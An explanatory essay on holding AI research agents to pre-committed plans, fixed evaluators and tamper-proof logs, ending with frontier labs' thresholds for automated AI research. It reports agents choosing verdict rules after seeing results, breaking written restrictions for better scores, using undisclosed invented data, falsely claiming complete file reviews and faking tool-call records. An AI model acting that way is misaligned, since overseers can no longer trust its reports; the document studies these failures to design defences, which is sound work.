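Missing rules cannot be the whole explanation, though. If 10 to 12 of the 18 verdicts came from runs without a rule, the other 6 to 8 came from the 8 runs that had one. And if the instruction had only raised the number of plans without a rule from 9 to 12, we would expect about 12 × 2/9 = 2.7 verdicts of support. The agent must also have treated its rules differently. It quoted the planned rule in 10 conclusions in the neutral runs but in only 2 under the instruction, so it left the rule unquoted in at least 6 of the 8 runs that had one. Some of the remaining rules may also have been easier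 to satisfy, since only 2 required a set number of significant outcomes, down from 6.

### A missing rule and a late one

Leaving out the verdict rule did not breach the instructions. The task listed eleven things for the plan to specify, from the target population to the sensitivity analyses, and a verdict rule was not one of them.

Suppose a run without a rule produces these hypothetical results. A larger immigrant *stock* (the foreign-born share of the population) is linked to lower support for five of the six policies, but the link is significant for only two. An index combining all six policies has no significant link with the stock, but has a significant negative link with the *flow* (the rate of new arrivals). The agent can now choose among rules like those that appeared in the experiment.

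| Rule for declaring "support" | Verdict |
|---|---|
| At least four of six policies show a significant negative link with the stock | Lack of support |
| The index shows a significant negative link with the stock | Lack of support |
| The index shows a significant negative link with the stock or the flow | Support |
| Most policies show a negative link with the stock, significant or not | Support |

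An agent can defend each rule in one sentence. If it chooses among the rules at this stage, it can reach either verdict without changing an estimate or hiding a result.

In its sixth run under the instruction, Claude Code wrote a rule of this kind in its conclusion, calling it "the decision rule I commit to here" although it already had the results. Sixteen of its 18 main effects pointed in the expected direction, and it decided that this amounted to support. The count is weaker evidence than it looks because the 18 estimates came from overlapping survey and country data, so they are not independent. If they were independent and equally likely to point either way, at least 16 would point in the expected direction only about once in 1,500 attempts.

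In the tenth run, the agent's main specification called for a test of the combined index, and the result was not significant. The agent acknowledged that "the conclusion is sensitive to the choice of summary statistic", then set the planned test aside and based its verdict on a looser count. The agent was candid about this, and a careful reader could have caught it, but someone who read only the verdict would have seen "support".

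### How much weight the experiment can bear

The experiment used one dataset, two agents and 20 runs per condition, and the large shift appeared in only one of the agents. Codex's resistance does not show that OpenAI's models resist in general, because newer ones had the highest rates of false findings in the simulated trials by Gunsilius and colleagues. The human teams received no instruction to favour the hypothesis, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have resisted one better.

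Claude Code was also acting on a request from the user, who wanted results that fitted the hypothesis. The task's general rules prohibited tuning results, but in most runs the agent gave priority to the request. Alizadeh and colleagues caution against reading this as deliberate deception.

The count of verdicts is also in doubt, because two ways of coding them disagree. For the main result, Alizadeh and colleagues coded the verdicts by hand and counted 2 of Claude Code's neutral runs as supporting the hypothesis. In a supplementary table, software that searched the conclusions for set phrases assigned 61% of Claude Code's neutral models to runs that supported it. Two runs could account for at most a fifth of the 1,058 models, since no run had more than 107. The hand coding is probably closer to the truth, because the researchers describe the software's classifications as approximations, but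 the gap shows how easily an automated check can misread a verdict written in prose.

### A reporter who can hide results but not invent them

Nobody held the agents to their plans. Kasy and Spiess (2022), in *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans*, work out mathematically how an overseer should deal with a reporter who has expert knowledge and always wants a favourable decision, such as a drug company seeking approval from a regulator. In their model the reporter can leave results out but cannot falsify them. The overseer cannot tell a hidden result from one that never existed, because an experiment may have failed or never taken place. Events unfold in this order:

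1. The overseer announces how the decision will depend on an advance message from the reporter and on the results that the reporter submits.
2. The reporter sends the message, drawing on private knowledge of which results will be available or which effects are likely.
3. The reporter sees the available results and chooses which of them to submit.
4. The overseer applies the announced rule.

One of their examples is a treatment tested at two sites. Site 1 has a 90% chance of producing a result, and site 2 has a 50% chance. The overseer wants to limit false positives to 5%, while the reporter wants a positive finding whatever the truth. The percentages below follow from these assumptions.

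| Overseer's rule | False positives when both sites have results | Chance of detecting a very large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Test whatever the reporter submits | About 11% | 95% |
| Require results from both sites | 5% | 45% |
| Use site 1 only | 5% | 90% |
| Let the reporter name the sites in advance, then require all of them | 5% | 95% |

With the trusting rule in the top row, the reporter can submit results from site 1, site 2 or both, whichever looks best. When there are ten possible results instead of two, false positives rise to nearly 50%. Requiring both sites prevents this, but the overseer then misses even a huge effect whenever one site fails. Using site 1 alone wastes the data from site 2.

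The advance message works because only the reporter knows which sites will deliver, and before seeing the data it has no reason to mislead the overseer about them. If it names a site that fails to deliver, it forfeits the positive finding, and if it leaves out a site that would deliver, it weakens its own test. After seeing the data, it would name the site with the better number. Kasy and Spiess prove that no decision rule can use the reporter's expertise without an advance message. They also show that a reporter who shares the overseer's aims does not need a plan.

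For hypothesis tests, they find that the overseer does best by letting the reporter choose any test in advance, provided its false-positive rate on the complete data is at most 5%. The overseer then applies that test and assumes the worst about anything missing. If t(X) is the probability that the chosen test gives a positive finding on complete data X, and the reporter submits only a part of the data, X_I, the overseer uses

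b(X_I) = the lowest value of t(X′) over all complete datasets X′ that agree with X_I.

Under the rule that requires four significant outcomes out of six, a reporter that submits three significant outcomes and withholds the rest gets no positive finding, because the missing three might all be insignificant. A reporter that submits four significant outcomes gets the finding, because the other two cannot change it. The reporter gains nothing by hiding a result, because submitting one can never hurt it.

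The best test can be complicated, but a simpler one may be nearly as good. In an example that Kasy and Spiess based on a published experiment about effort and pay, the best test had an average power (the chance of detecting a real effect) of 52%, and a standard test had 50%. The gap was wider, 32% against 26%, when the reporter did not know which results would be available. An overseer can therefore ask for a simple rule with little loss of power when the data are certain to exist.

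### Making the verdict rule compulsory

In the model, the reporter may hide results but the overseer works out the verdict. In the experiment, Claude Code wrote the verdict itself, so it had no need to hide anything. The model therefore does not predict what Claude Code did, but the model's treatment of missing results suggests a remedy. If a plan contains no verdict rule, the overseer can assume the least favourable rule and refuse a positive verdict.

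If Alizadeh and colleagues had recorded "lack of support" for every run without a planned rule, Claude Code's verdicts of support would have fallen from 18 to between 6 and 8 under the instruction to favour the hypothesis, and from 2 to 0 under the neutral instruction. For the remaining runs, somebody other than the agent has to apply the rule, as the overseer does in the model. It is unknown how many of their verdicts would survive, but the tenth run's would not if the overseer held it to the planned index test.

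This penalty is fair only if the template asks for a rule. Codex wrote no explicit rule in any of its neutral plans, yet 3 of its 20 verdicts were of support, which is close to the human rate, so a missing rule is not evidence of bias. A compulsory field for the rule removes the ambiguity, because an agent that leaves it blank has failed to follow the template. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) similarly proposes that researchers who advise governments fix both the estimation method and the decision rule before collecting data.

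In the weekly report on unauthorised actions, the manager can apply the same principle to every field. If the agent leaves out the rate for privileged actions, the manager assumes the rate reached the 4.5% threshold and suspends access. If the agent does not propose a required verdict rule, it cannot claim an improvement that week.

An agent may still find that its planned rule was poor. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) models researchers who, in that position, report both the planned estimate and the later one. The agent in the tenth run could have done the same by reporting "lack of support" as its verdict and the count as an exploratory result.

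Making the field compulsory also gives an agent a reason to fill it with a lenient rule. Under the instruction to favour the hypothesis, Codex's use of "stock or flow" rules rose from 1 run to 5. Such a rule can be strict enough. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, half of the false positives are negative, so two such tests produce false support at most 5% of the time. But if the rule accepts a significant link between either measure and any of the six policies, it involves twelve tests and could produce false support up to 30% of the time. The two versions sound almost equally reasonable, but an overseer can distinguish them by shuffling the immigration figures among countries many times and applying the proposed rule to each shuffled dataset. If more than 5% of the shuffled datasets count as "support", the agent has to propose a stricter rule.

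## Fixed evaluators, complete logs and data that do not yet exist

A compulsory verdict rule stops an agent from choosing its conclusion after seeing the results, but only if the agent wrote the rule first. In a clinical trial, dates are good evidence that the rule came first, because recruiting and following patients takes years and leaves records in hospitals. An AI agent can run an experiment in minutes, leave the result unreported, write a plan that fits it and run the experiment again. An overseer can make such backdating harder by requiring the plan before the data can exist, by having fixed code calculate the figures, and by keeping a log of everything the agent does.

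### What a timestamp proves

Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that pre-registration has little to offer for experiments on language models. The expense of ordinary experiments discourages researchers from running many and reporting one. When an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they found it hard to see what registering it would achieve. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because nothing else limits how many versions researchers try. Experiments on people leave researchers many choices, but each extra version takes time and money. Standard machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed test data and metrics leave fewer choices. Experiments on AI agents are cheap to rerun and leave many choices. Vaccaro adds that researchers who pool published studies can reanalyse the same literature endlessly at almost no cost, and they now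 have a well-established register, PROSPERO.

This reply shows that cheap experiments need some restraint, but it doesn't show that a register provides it. At a dollar and 30 seconds each, all 2,430 specifications in Vaccaro's anchoring simulation would cost $2,430 and take about 20 hours to run one after another. An agent could run them all, register the one with the most striking result and then run it again. The timestamp would be genuine, and the result would probably hold up when someone else repeated the experiment, because a model tends to give similar answers to the same prompts.

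Such a result can even look robust. Vaccaro's simulation covered nine models, and there are 84 ways to choose three of them. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all showed human-like anchoring and report only those. Publishing the code would not expose this, since the code reproduces only the specifications that the researcher kept.

Vaccaro's template for registering AI experiments narrows these choices. Besides the exact model, prompts, outcome and test, researchers must specify:

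- the computing budget, including limits on output length, time and retries, because an agent with more room to think may adopt a different strategy
- what happens when the model refuses to answer, since researchers can drop refusals, retry them or count them as a category of their own
- the version and prompt of any language model that grades the answers
- the date of access, because a provider may change a model's behaviour without changing its name
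- any planned adjustments after a pilot test, such as adding 500 tokens (units of text) of context if accuracy is below 20%

If researchers plan to test several models or wordings, they must list all of them beforehand and report every result. These entries make the registered experiment precise, but the overseer still has to trust the researchers' account of what happened before registration.

### Registering for a model that nobody can run yet

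*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes a way to rule out a private rehearsal:

1. Researchers settle on their prompts, settings and analysis using existing models.
2. They register all of this, together with a rule for deciding which future models qualify.
3. They wait until a company releases a qualifying model.
4. They run the registered analysis on the first such model and report the result.

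The rule in step 2 must be precise enough for an outsider to apply to any new release. Otherwise the researchers could reject an inconvenient model and wait for another. They can set a minimum benchmark score or a maximum price, and should state what they will do if a company launches a new family of models.

The researchers tested the protocol by acting as someone who wants a false result. In one task, a language model judged whether each of 100 peer reviews was AI-generated. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the true share should be zero. In the other task, the model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged on which day the person had eaten fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change these people's diets, and calories were lower on the second day in about half the pairs.

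They tried 11 configurations, which differed in the wording of the prompt, the number of items per prompt and the settings that control randomness. One prompt suggested that healthier substitutions on the second day could mean a lower intake. A configuration counted as a *hack* if it raised the answer at least three percentage points above the truth. The researchers ran all 11 on 14 existing models, registered their plan on 25 March 2026 and then tested six models that came out later. The first was xAI's Grok 4.20, released six days after registration.

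| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Desired false result | Some reviews are AI-generated | The second day is usually lower in calories |
| Counted as a hack | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| Hacks across all 20 models | 23 | 44 |
| Failed to carry over to the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| Hacks on GPT 5.4, the last model before registration | 1 | 6 |
| Failed to carry over to Grok 4.20 | 1 | 5 |

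Six of the seven hacks in the registered test failed on the new model. Seven cases are few, and the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 49% to 97% even if the cases are treated as independent. The researchers disclose in a footnote that their plan had not listed GPT 5.4 among the existing models. Using it did not inflate their result, because if they had started from the previous model, GPT 5.3, all five of its hacks would have failed.

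The food-diary figures are less impressive than they look, because most of the hacks were probably flukes. A model with no tendency either way would score 53 or more out of 100 by chance about 31% of the time. In the published results, 44 of 184 usable combinations of model and configuration (24%) reached that threshold. If success on one model did not predict success on the next, about 76% of the hacks would have failed on the next model, close to the 73% observed. Only two of the 184 combinations reached 59%, the level that a conventional significance test would require with 100 pairs.

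A researcher who tries many configurations will also pick up flukes, so blocking them is useful. But the peer-review task shows that some hacks persist. Only 23 of its 197 usable combinations (12%) crossed the line, so if results were unrelated, hacks would have failed to carry over about 88% of the time, compared with the observed 74%. Four of the six hacks that carried over came from prompts that presented ten reviews at once. Waiting for a new model will not block a hack that relies on a prompt that misleads many models, or on a lenient metric.

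A dishonest researcher could also register the configuration with the most extreme result, or the one that had succeeded most often so far. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks under either strategy. It blocked at least half when each company's models were analysed separately, though some of those groups were very small. The researchers also resampled the food diaries to create real differences. The next model confirmed these about as often as the original model did on a second measurement, so the protocol did not noticeably reduce the chance of detecting a true effect.

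Using a newer model without registering first would not give the same protection. On Grok 4.20, three of the 11 configurations produced a hack in the food-diary task, including two that had not worked on GPT 5.4. Someone free to search for working configurations after the release would have found them. A researcher could also file many registrations in private and show only the one that worked. The registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates, and the Open Science Framework eventually makes registrations public. An overseer can accept only one plan per question and have a custodian hold it.

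The median wait for the next qualifying model would have been about ten days from August 2025 to May 2026, which is short by research standards. New data can also take the place of a new model, as next week's log does in the weekly report. A company that wants evidence that its agent sorts customer complaints correctly can register the test now and run it on complaints written afterwards.

### Code that the agent cannot change

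Sometimes the overseer wants the agent to search. An agent looking for a better forecasting method has to try many, so the plan cannot limit it to one. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, describes a protocol that lets the agent search freely but fixes how it is scored. The protocol uses four files, which have rough counterparts in the weekly report on unauthorised actions.

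| File | Shin's experiment | Weekly report |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction contract | The goal, the rules and a budget of about 200 attempts | The manager's instructions |
| Fixed evaluator | A program that runs each method on the same data and calculates its error | A program that calculates the rates and the verdict |
| Editable script | The forecasting method, the only file that the agent may change | The agent's commentary |
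| Log | Every attempt, its score and whether the agent kept it | Every action |

The agent changes the script and runs the evaluator. It must log the score before deciding whether to keep the change, so an interruption is unlikely to erase the record of a failure. It keeps the change if the score improves, and otherwise restores the previous version. After the search, the researcher scores the final method once on a *holdout*, data the agent had no access to.

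Shin asked Claude Code to combine the predictions of 23 professional forecasters into one forecast of economic growth in the euro area. The simple average of such predictions is known to be hard to beat. In three separate runs, Claude Code made 661 attempts, of which 149 improved the score, 504 did not and eight crashed. An ordinary paper would have reported only the winning methods.

The next table gives each method's forecast error (the root mean squared error, which penalises large misses heavily) relative to the simple average. Negative numbers are improvements.

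| Method | Data used in the search, to 2016 | Holdout, 2017–2025 | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | −14% | −5% | −14% |
| Run 2 | −49% | −19% | −26% |
| Run 3 | −19% | +9% | +17% |
| Average of up to six forecasters, a published method | −5% | −3% | −7% |

Runs 1 and 2 still beat the simple average and the published methods on the holdout, but their advantage over the simple average shrank by more than half. Run 3's advantage disappeared. Anyone who had seen only the search scores would have preferred Run 3 to Run 1.

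Even the surviving gains are uncertain. The holdout has only 36 quarters, and the p-values for Runs 1 and 2 are 0.18 and 0.13, which Shin treats as descriptive. When Shin rebuilt the dataset from current official figures, Run 3 was 4% better than the average on the holdout instead of 9% worse, which suggests that its result was mostly noise.

The holdout was also less secure than an unreleased model. Shin assembled it only after the search, so the agent could not find it in its working folder. But the quarters from 2017 to 2025 had already passed when the agent began, so the language model could have learned about them in training. An agent with internet access could also have downloaded the figures. Shin recommends cutting off that access during the search, and warns that a holdout stops working if researchers repeatedly consult it and revise the method in response.

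The log also showed the agent departing from its instructions, which could not be seen in the scores. Shin had told the agent to find a way of tuning one particular method and not to combine it with others, though the contract also encouraged "more radical approaches" if the agent ran out of ideas. All three runs began by tuning the method and gradually moved away from it. Run 2, the most successful, ended up ranking forecasters by recent accuracy, taking the median of the best ones and correcting for the latest error. That correction was outside the written instructions, and without it the run's advantage on the holdout would have been 1% instead of 19%.

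Software can check whether the agent changed the wrong file, and the evaluator can withhold future data from the script. But no simple check can tell whether a forecasting program counts as "combining with other methods", and Shin found that an agent may break a written restriction like this to get a better score. A manager should therefore put as much of the commitment as possible into code. For example, a program that counts every row in the log can replace the instruction "exclude nothing", which an agent can reinterpret.

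In Shin's setup, the version history would reveal a change to the evaluator, but nothing physically prevented one. The weekly report needs stronger separation between the agent and the evaluator, because the agent has an interest in the result. The manager can run the evaluator on a machine the agent cannot reach and paste the agent's commentary underneath the output.

Fixing the evaluator's code is useful only if the score it calculates is appropriate. Shin points out that if the evaluator returned a p-value from the data used in the search, the same loop would automate p-hacking. The protocol also does not produce a valid p-value for the winning method, because that would require a statistical correction for the search.

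### What logs reveal to an auditor

The earlier claim that AI research systems p-hack without human direction rests partly on *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025). In it, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research from idea to finished paper. To keep the systems from relying on remembered results, the researchers invented a task in which a program learns a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes.

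Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They fit a model on the training data, compare versions on the validation data and use the test data once, at the end. Choosing among versions by their test scores makes the winner look better than it is. Luo and colleagues checked for this by taking five completed experiments that ranked the same way on all three parts, then reversing the test scores and leaving the training and validation scores unchanged. A system that ignored test results would have kept its choice. Both systems favoured experiments with strong test scores, even when the training or validation results were weak.

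In a separate test of metric choice, Luo and colleagues gave the systems two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one weighted towards sequences with many shapes and the other towards sequences with many colours. They then corrupted some of the test labels so that the systems would score worse on one measure. They found no evidence that the systems deliberately reported the more flattering measure. But the choice depended on the order in which the task description listed the measures, and the systems sometimes replaced the requested measures with others. An arbitrary substitution can damage an overseer's comparison of this month with last month as much as a self-serving one can, and a fixed evaluator prevents both.

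The systems also changed the data. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues had flipped 30% of the labels at random, so a program that learned the hidden rule perfectly would score about 70%. Agent Laboratory reported 71% in one run. According to its code, it had used only part of the data, but the finished paper did not mention this. In another run it created an artificial dataset, which the log attributed to faster prototyping, and the paper did not disclose that either. The AI Scientist v2 also used reduced or invented datasets in several runs.

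Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to judge whether a piece of research contained one of these faults. With only the finished paper, it was right 51% of the time, little better than chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. The systems and the language models behind them date from 2025, so these rates may not apply to current ones. Logs and code are likely to remain useful, though, because an auditor cannot detect a discarded dataset from a paper that does not mention it.

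### A complete form with false entries

Even when the manager has fixed the metrics and code calculates them, some parts of a report still depend on the agent's own account, such as which documents it read before concluding that there was no problem. A template can require the agent to list these documents, but it can't ensure that the list is accurate.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents misreport such work. Twelve language models were given five review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service with 100 files and a check of 240 mathematical proofs. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of them. All the files fitted in the context window of each of the eight proprietary models. The instructions did not pressure the agents to deceive, and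 asked them to explain the scope of their review, which gave them a place in every report to admit gaps.

Smyth and colleagues counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file. They had also planted defects in the files, such as a backup job that reported success while failing.

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read at least one line of every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
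| Left files unread and disclosed the gap | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Smyth and colleagues call an incomplete run misleading if the agent either claimed full coverage or failed to disclose the gap. By this definition, 80.4% of incomplete runs were misleading, with rates ranging from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. They did not need to infer the agent's intentions, because they compared its final report with the record of what it had opened.

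False claims of a complete review matter to anyone relying on the report, because agents that made them missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed the most, so a manager who judged reports only by the number of defects found would have ranked theirs last. They missed more partly because many of the admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were hard to spot.

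The models also misled in different ways. Grok 4.6 claimed full coverage in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but in 54 it did not mention the gap. A compulsory coverage field would require agents to state their coverage. Some might then admit the gap, but others might enter a false figure, just as some had already falsely claimed a complete review.

More thorough work did not make the remaining incomplete reviews more honest. In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of *subagents*, additional agents that take over part of a task. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 out of 600 when subagents were prohibited to 195 out of 600 when they were required, but the share of these that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. As a share of all 600 runs, misleading reviews fell from 46% to about 31%. A manager would use the share among incomplete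 reviews to judge how far to trust a review that turns out to be incomplete, and the share of all runs to estimate how often a misleading review will arrive.

These rates are not estimates for ordinary office work. Smyth and colleagues used large, scattered collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. A language model judged whether each report disclosed its gaps. A program calculated from the logs that 67.9% of runs were incomplete, so that figure does not depend on the language model's judgement.

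### A coverage field calculated from the log

The same calculation can fill in the coverage field of a report. A program first removes differences in capital letters, punctuation and spacing, then finds every line that appears in only one file. It searches the agent's log for these lines and calculates two figures:

- file coverage = files with at least one such line in the log / all files on the list
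- line coverage = such lines in the log / all such lines in the files

Coverage must be measured by line as well as by file, because an agent can reach 100% file coverage by reading one line of each file. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines. The program that measures coverage must include the logs of any subagents, or it will count what they read as unread. It also needs a list of required files that the overseer drew up beforehand, because an agent that chooses the list can leave out whatever it did not read.

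Suppose the manager extends the weekly report and asks the agent to review 200 requests for privileged access. The numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Requests on the manager's list | 200 | Program |
| Requests opened | 188 (94%) | Program |
| Lines read | 7,800 of 12,000 (65%) | Program |
| Requests not opened | Reference numbers of all 12 | Program |
| Planted faulty requests detected | 3 of 4 | Program |
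| Problems found, and reasons for any gaps | Free text | Agent |

The verdict rule could allow "no problems found" only if the agent opened all 200 requests and read every line. In this case the program would print "review incomplete: 12 requests not opened, 35% of lines unread", whatever the agent wrote. If the agent had a good reason to skip them, such as a duplicate entry, it can give that reason in the last field, and the manager decides whether to accept it.

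A coverage field measures how much the agent opened, not whether it paid attention. An agent could score 100% by printing all 200 files with one command. In the experiment, agents that had seen all the evidence for a planted defect still failed to report it 16.8% of the time. Some that approved a faulty proof restated the wrong step in its correct form, as if they had recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file. The manager's report includes planted requests for this reason. If the agent doesn't know which requests are planted, it can't find them just by opening every file. Four are too few to judge a single week, but over several months they would show how reliable a clean review is.

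The calculation also depends on the log being genuine. Smyth and colleagues mention a recent incident in which some agents' transcripts contained fake records of tool calls (commands to other software). The systems that the agent uses, such as the file server, should therefore write the log directly to storage that the agent cannot edit. If the server has no record of sending a file, the agent's claim to have read it should not count.

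## Thresholds and report templates in frontier AI safety frameworks

The companies that build the most capable AI systems also report on their own work, and their overseers are governments, customers and the public. Each company publishes a *frontier safety framework*, a policy that names the capabilities it would consider dangerous and explains how it will look for them and what it will do if it finds them. Unlike the manager in the weekly-report example, most of these overseers can't write the reporter's rules or store its log out of its reach.

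### What the frameworks fix

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The policy in effect sets a report template, because each report must cover the threats considered, the test results, the safeguards, the remaining risk, any thresholds crossed and any departures from the practices described in the previous report.

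The policy does not fix the metrics, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It had dropped prespecified evaluations in October 2024 because predefined tests might miss new risks and its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These are fair objections to fixing metrics years ahead, but a company could still fix its metrics a month before each report.

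The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on each report. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on other developers posing similar risks, the board and the trust must approve it too.

Other frameworks handle the automation of AI research differently. The entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe the versions of April and September 2025.

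| | Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | EU *Code of Practice* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for AI research | Twice the baseline pace of progress, plausibly because of automation | "Critical": a superhuman AI researcher, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Each company sets its own risk tiers, which must be measurable |
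| Named measure | None | Time between generations | None | Chosen by the company |
| Report | Every 3–6 months | For each model covered | For models that reach an alert level | Before release, then at least every six months for the most capable models |
| Who judges | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal group; the board can overrule | Internal councils | The company, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office |
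| Who may amend the framework | The board, after consulting the trust | The company | The company | The company, which must send changes to the AI Office |

OpenAI's wording comes closest to a metric definition because it specifies a quantity, a baseline year and a multiple. People still have to decide which models are a generation apart.

The EU code helps companies show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Its Model Report has fixed headings, including the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable and any reports by outside evaluators. The company must also supply at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection prevents the company from showing only its model's best answers, although the company still chooses most of the tests. The full report goes to the AI Office, so the public may see only a summary.

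### How to measure a doubling

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met in either of two cases. One is a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has four parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at double the baseline rate.
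- The doubled rate must hold against two baselines: the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that automation, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

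Gains compound, so doubling the rate of progress squares a year's gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, the gain would be 81-fold.

In practice, Anthropic tracks capabilities with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, distinguishes this internal version from the public one. To measure acceleration, an analyst picks a date at which the trend may have changed and divides the index's growth rate after that date by its growth rate before. The policy does not specify the index or the date.

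The answer can depend on which date is chosen. In a hypothetical example, the index rises by 3, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 8 points in six successive quarters.

| Trend assumed to change after | Average rise before | Average rise after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter | 3.00 | 5.67 | 1.89 |
| Fourth quarter | 3.25 | 6.50 | 2.00 |
| Fifth quarter | 3.60 | 8.00 | 2.22 |

According to *Overview*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card, the acceleration in progress ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on the date chosen. Anthropic attributed the faster progress to human research and therefore concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

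The most detailed outside estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research with access to internal data. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, METR found that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI.

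This estimate depends on including models that Anthropic has not released, so outsiders cannot recompute it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi's commentary on METR's findings, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump at Mythos.

The choice between progress and productivity matters even more. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Such self-reports may be far too high, but a company that could choose its metric afterwards could truthfully publish either 12 or 1.9, depending on whether it wanted to impress investors or reassure regulators. Anthropic's policy rules this out by stating that twice the productivity is not the same as twice the progress.

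However, the policy has no rule for deciding whether an uncertain estimate meets the threshold. If the best estimate must reach 2, METR's figure of 1.9 falls short. If the threshold counts as met unless the data rule out a doubling, the same figure meets it, because the interval includes 2. A cautious overseer would prefer the second rule, while a company that wants to move quickly would prefer the first, so the policy should specify one before the next estimate arrives.

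### From "less than 2" to "met"

Anthropic's published position changed quickly in the second half of 2026. Most of this sequence of changes comes from *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), which compares successive versions of the prospectus Anthropic filed before its planned share sale.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| July | System card for Claude Opus 5 | The model does not cross the threshold |
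| August | Risk Report | AI progress has accelerated by less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Prospectus | Anthropic may notice a significant acceleration only after it has happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | This has already happened in the past; Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model has not met the threshold, but this is uncertain |
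| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress |

The August statement, "less than 2", shows how a threshold can make a true figure misleading. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the Risk Report put the best estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but called a true value above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. "Less than 2" would also have been true if the estimate had been 1.2. A template could prevent this ambiguity by requiring the estimate and its interval next to the threshold.

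METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, read the later evidence differently and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

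The last two rows of the table are consistent, because the system card concerns one model and the prospectus concerns the pace of research as a whole. Allowing a company to act on expectations is also sensible, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But an expectation is harder to audit than a measurement, and the prospectus does not specify which future models Anthropic expects to accelerate research, by how much or when.

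Outsiders also lack the evidence for the measurements already made. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what drives the speedup would give other developers a roadmap. That is a good reason to withhold research methods, but it applies less clearly to index scores, which a trusted custodian could hold and recalculate without publishing them.

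### What crossing the threshold triggers

In the weekly report, a rate of 4.5% suspends the agent's access, whereas Anthropic's threshold has no comparable automatic consequence. The company plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of its AI development, systematic checks on its models' behaviour and better internal testing of safeguards. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but does not promise to follow them alone. It does promise to delay development as needed if it has a clear lead over competitors, or if all of them have strong safeguards that it has yet to match.

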